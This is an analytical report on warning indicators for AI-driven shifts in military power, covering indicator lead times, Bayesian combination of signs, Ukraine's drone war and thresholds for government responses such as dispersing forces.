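Measures that belong to different pathways are better shown separately. Country A might be close to a cyber breakout while country B is close to having enough drones to exhaust A's defences. Neither the average nor the lowest score would reveal both threats.

Lowy Institute's *US widens lead in Asian power stakes, but loses ground to China* (2024) reports that the overall American lead in Lowy's index grew that year while the military lead shrank, and that China overtook the United States in military posture in Asia for the first time. Anyone watching only the total would have thought the military balance was moving in America's favor.

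The weights matter most when two countries have similar scores. Lowy found that its data affected the rankings more than its weights did. This is plausible across 27 countries, since few sensible weightings would put Nepal above Japan. But moving seven percentage points of weight from defence networks to economic relationships would have put China ahead of the United States in 2025.

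## Sorting leading from lagging indicators and combining them

A composite score also hides timing. More AI chips and more drone hits might raise it equally, although the chips can arrive years before military power changes and the hits come only afterwards. The table ranks the families of indicators by lead time, the gap between a sign's first appearance and a change in fielded military power. The ratings are rough and assume a country at peace.

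| Family | Lead time | Strength as a sign of a shift | Visibility to outsiders | Ease of faking | Basis of the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 to 5 years | Weak | Good for large data centres, poor for rented or smuggled chips | Hard for buildings, easy for national totals | Judgement |
| Budgets and contracts | 1 to 4 years | Weak for requests, fairly strong for repeat production orders | Good in the United States, poor in China | Easy for requests, costly for signed contracts | Evidence, mostly American |
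| Doctrine and organisation | 1 to 3 years | Moderate | Moderate | Easy for new names, hard for changed promotions | A few historical cases |
| AI research automation | 1 to 3 years, perhaps months for cyber | Weak to moderate | Very poor | Easy, since companies choose what to publish | Judgement |
| Ties between developers and the state | 6 months to 2 years | Weak for contracts, strong for state control of compute | Moderate in the United States, poor in China | Moderate | Judgement |
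| Tests and exercises | Months to 2 years | Weak for demonstrations, strong for exercises under jamming | Good for successes, poor for failures | Easy for demonstrations | Judgement |
| Production | Weeks to a year | Fairly strong | Moderate | Easy for claims, harder for deliveries | Evidence |
| Combat use | None | Strongest | Good | Easy for hit rates, hard for captured ground | Evidence |

Early signs are ambiguous because many steps still have to follow them. Suppose a country has built a large data centre. For the military balance to shift, it must still train a strong model, get the model to its armed forces, order new weapons, build them and train units to use them. If each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17 percent. Once the weapons are on order, only two steps remain and the chance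 is 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 49 percent.

Waiting improves the odds but uses up time, so a government also needs to know

usable warning = lead time − time to confirm the sign − time to respond.

Suppose a realistic exercise takes place a year before a capability is ready, and analysts need three months to confirm what happened. That leaves the opposing government nine months to respond. If it can disperse its aircraft in two months, it has seven months to spare, but a missile factory expansion that takes two years would finish 15 months after the capability is ready.

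Repeat production orders are probably the best compromise in the table, since they are placed before the weapons arrive and cost the buyer a lot of money. Cyber capabilities have no comparable indicator because few steps separate a capable model from an attack. A government may therefore have to act on weak signs or none.

### How firm the lead times are

The lead times for budgets and production are based on delivery records. For example, CSIS gives a figure of 52 months from a missile's budget proposal to its last delivery, and Horowitz and colleagues report that the Pentagon's drone programme had ordered 22,320 drones by about June 2026 but that manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000.

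Satellite images can show when a data centre will open, but nobody has measured how long a country then takes to turn its computing capacity into military power. Pruet and colleagues point out that there are no established measures of how much compute a nation has for running models or how quickly it could mobilise it.

The lead time for research automation is the least certain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has substantially revised its forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately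 slowed down. They infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that by November had been less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

These forecasts cover only research. Any estimate of the further delay between automated research and fielded weapons is a guess, because no country has yet gone from one to the other.

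### Compute and research, or adoption and production

Specialists disagree about which indicators in the table deserve the most weight. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute "the most robust tracker of AI capabilities", citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark performance. They also imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if research overall went only ten times as fast as it does today, a decade of progress would take a year, and they expect the result to speed up all later military innovation.

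Aschenbrenner argues similarly in the *The Free World Must Prevail* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the United States could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth, and still preserve the military balance, but that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive advantage. If he is right, an analyst who waits for production figures will see the shift too late to respond.

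In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz instead compares AI to the combustion engine, which changed many weapons but was not itself a weapon. He argues in CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that the spread of cheap precision strike is the sort of disruption that can transform the balance. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describes an "adoption competition" and notes that AI takes only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. RAND's warfare team similarly concludes, according to ScienceBlog, that the advantage might go to whichever side best carries out the transition to AI, rather than the side with the cleverest algorithm.

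*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of export controls, argues that a compute threshold misses dangerous systems that need little compute and catches large models with no military use. Ukraine, for example, uses models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia modules about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The paper also describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. This objection to regulation applies equally to a watch list.

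The two sides are partly talking about different things. Compute's correlation with benchmark scores doesn't show that it predicts success in battle, and a small model that recognises tanks is no evidence about a future system that could invent weapons. The main question is whether faster research would also shorten the later steps. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects delays in those steps to remain, and thinks the largest military gains may go to whoever uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, takes a middle position, arguing that ideas cross borders too easily to hoard, so the advantage depends on compute, talent and the ability to field systems quickly.

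The disagreement would matter most if the signs pointed in opposite directions:

| Observation | Reading that favours compute and research | Reading that favours adoption and production |
|---|---|---|
| American research doubles its pace again, but the Pentagon takes a year to get each new model | The American lead may soon be decisive | The military balance has hardly moved |
| Chinese models fall a year behind, but China builds 20,000 drones that can cross the Taiwan Strait without pilots | China is losing the more important contest | The balance over Taiwan is moving towards China |
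| A Chinese laboratory automates most of its research, but the army orders nothing new | Raise the alarm now | Wait for orders |

The time from a weapon's design to its delivery would help settle the argument. If the country with the most automated research began to deliver new missiles in months instead of years, that would support Hendrycks and colleagues. Delivery times that stayed the same after several years of research running five times faster would support Horowitz and RAND.

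Until then, it makes sense to give indicators of compute and research more weight when tracking a cyber breakout, and those of production and adoption more weight for a mass of cheap drones. Tracking a threat to submarines would require both.

### The order of events in Ukraine

Ukraine offers a partial test of the ranking. Besides its output figures, Euromaidan Press reports the revenue of Ukrainian drone companies, which can serve as a proxy for budgets.

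| Year | Drone companies' revenue | Organisation | Drones made | Ground fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not given; net losses of over 2 billion hryvnias | No separate drone branch | Not given | Ukraine retakes land around Kharkiv and Kherson |
| 2023 | 44 billion hryvnias | No separate drone branch | 800,000 | Ukraine's summer offensive stalls |
| 2024 | Up to 100 billion hryvnias | Ukraine creates a drone branch | 2.2 million | Russia slowly gains ground in the east |
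| 2025 | Not given | A drone commander takes over the branch | At least 4 million | Russia gains ground through the year |
| 2026 | Not given | The branch continues | 5 to 7 million forecast | Ukraine retakes 78 square miles in five days in February |

Money and production moved first, the drone branch followed, and the change on the ground came last. Annual figures can't show whether money came before production, because both grew in 2024, revenue about 2.3 times and output about 2.75 times. Companies also record revenue only when they make a sale, which may be long after a government decides to buy.

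The answer also depends on what counts as a battlefield effect. Horowitz and colleagues write that drones have caused 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone "for years now". Measured by casualties, the effect came well before territory shifted in Ukraine's favour.

Production would have been a misleading sign of a coming Ukrainian advantage. Output grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, yet Russia was still advancing, and *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (Kirichenko, December 2025) judged that Russia had pulled ahead. The table's lead times refer to a country's own fielded power, but the balance also depends on what its opponent does.

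Reports of a turning point were unreliable too. CEPA's *Inside Ukraine's Drone High Command* credits operations such as Ukraine's 2024 strike on an ammunition depot in Russia's Tver region with having "steadily shifted the war's momentum", but Russia then gained ground for another year. Similar claims in 2026 have better support. *New drones are giving Ukraine a battlefield advantage* (Ma, 2026) made one in April, and *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) made another in July, by which time Ukraine had retaken territory.

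Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change in 2026 mainly to large numbers of precise strikes, including on targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian drones hit radars, jamming equipment and supply routes, which made it harder for Russia to stop the next attack. The number of drones with that range, compared with Russia's ability to stop them, would therefore have been a better indicator than total drone output.

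Tracking national compute would have given no warning, which supports Gupta and Reddie's view as it applies to this pathway. But the Ukraine case can't settle the wider dispute, because neither side had a large lead in automated research. The war also shortened the timetable. CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective* describes design cycles of weeks instead of years, and a country at peace would probably move more slowly. Ukraine's gains have been small, so the case shows the timing of a change in momentum rather than of a decisive shift.

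### Combining signs that share a cause

Signs are easier to combine using odds than probabilities. A 5 percent probability means odds of 1 to 19, and each independent sign multiplies the first number by its likelihood ratio. Two independent signs that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 therefore raise the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46 percent. If both signs reflect the same cause, the probability rises only to about 17 percent. Most pairs fall between these two cases.

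Suppose a Chinese laboratory stops publishing and its government restricts its researchers' travel. Each sign appears in 80 percent of breakouts and 20 percent of other situations. But a general campaign against spying could cause both, so where there is no breakout, a laboratory that has stopped publishing has a 50 percent chance of facing travel limits. Where there is a breakout, that chance is 85 percent. The travel limits then have a ratio of only 0.85 ÷ 0.50 = 1.7, and the odds become

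1 × 4 × 1.7 : 19 = 6.8 : 19, and 6.8 ÷ (6.8 + 19) ≈ 26 percent.

The analyst therefore has to ask how likely the second sign was, given that the first had already appeared.

The reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how large the error can be. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment the biggest source for their new forecast. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) bases its argument on the public version, and *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports both the assessment and the forecast. An analyst who gave each of these four sources a likelihood ratio of 4 and treated them as independent would raise a 5 percent probability to 93 percent. Treating them as one sign would raise it to 17 percent.

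A practical method is to group signs by their likely cause, use only the strongest sign in each group, and multiply across the groups. Signs from different steps and organisations are most likely to be independent. For example, a research speed-up in a laboratory, an order from a procurement office and an exercise by a coastal brigade are a better set than three measures of the same laboratory's progress.

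Missing signs belong in the calculation too. A sign that appears in 80 percent of breakouts and 20 percent of other situations has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 when it is absent. If two independent signs are present and a third is missing, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 4, which brings the probability back to 17 percent. But a missing sign counts this way only if it has had time to appear. A lack of new drone factories means little a month after a breakthrough in guidance software and much more three years later.

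### Thresholds and reviews

People can still disagree about whether a threshold set in advance has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause, as opposed to extra compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

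METR's central estimate falls just short of a doubling, but the upper end of its interval exceeds a doubling. The cause is even harder to check because, as 凤凰网 notes, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but omitted the supporting evidence from its public report. A threshold on a watch list should therefore specify which part of the interval counts and use evidence the analyst can obtain.

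Usable warning limits how long an office can wait between reviews. If a sign appears 12 months before a shift, takes three months to confirm and calls for a response that takes six, the office has only three months to notice it, and an annual review could easily come too late.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), which found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario. Later data raised this to about 75 percent. The group had tentatively planned quarterly forecasts but issued an extra one within days of METR's report. A warning office should likewise schedule regular reviews and set a rule for calling early ones. It should also keep its old estimates so that it can check whether its errors lean in one direction.

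### Choosing a response

An alarm should trigger a decision that the government has already agreed on. Acting makes sense when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of a breakout, *M* the harm that acting in time would prevent and *F* the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, then a government should act when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

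The costs below are invented, but they show why different responses need different thresholds.

| Alarm | Decision | *F* : *M* | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Buy satellite images, question experts and hold the next review sooner | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Prepare | Install backup systems, order slow-to-make parts and rehearse a response | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Respond | Disperse forces and expand weapons production | 1 : 1 | 50% |

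The 17 percent from a single sign justifies only a watch. The two partly related signs raise the figure to 26 percent, which is enough to prepare. Even two independent signs, at 46 percent, fall just short of the threshold for dispersing forces. Each alarm should also have an expiry date, or an office may keep forces dispersed long after the reason for it has gone.

Missing a warning does the most harm when the response takes a long time. Even Fearon, who expects defenders to find countermeasures, notes that they would need time to build them. A government that misses the early signs may still be able to move aircraft, but it can't quickly replace a stock of interceptors.

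A false alarm can waste money, but it can also lead to an attack. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most relevant path from an AI race to war is a preventive attack prompted by a rival's "real or imagined" progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. They describe an escalation from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

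Suppose wrongly attacking a rival's data centres would do 19 times as much harm as a justified attack would prevent. A government would need to be more than 95 percent sure the threat was real before attacking. If it started at 5 percent, it would need five independent signs, each four times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not. Early indicators are unlikely to provide that much evidence. Even a correct warning might not justify an attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear war.

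Mueller also doubts that falling behind would always provoke an attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let American laboratories reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. If the United States raised an alarm because it assumed China must be racing, it could therefore start a race that Beijing had not planned. Kreps describes how states that can't judge each other's capabilities assume the worst and expand their own, which alarms the other side.

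Such a race would also make the evidence less reliable. If the United States doubled its spending on military AI after a false alarm and China followed, the Chinese increase would seem to confirm the original warning. An analyst should therefore record American actions beside each Chinese sign, and lower the sign's likelihood ratio when it looks like a reaction to them.

The wording of a warning also affects the risk of an attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state falling behind has little reason to attack if AI brings gradual gains, but may feel pressure to strike before it is too late if the gains are sudden and decisive. Announcing that a rival is close to a breakout is therefore more dangerous than saying it is slowly improving, and officials should have stronger evidence before they do so.
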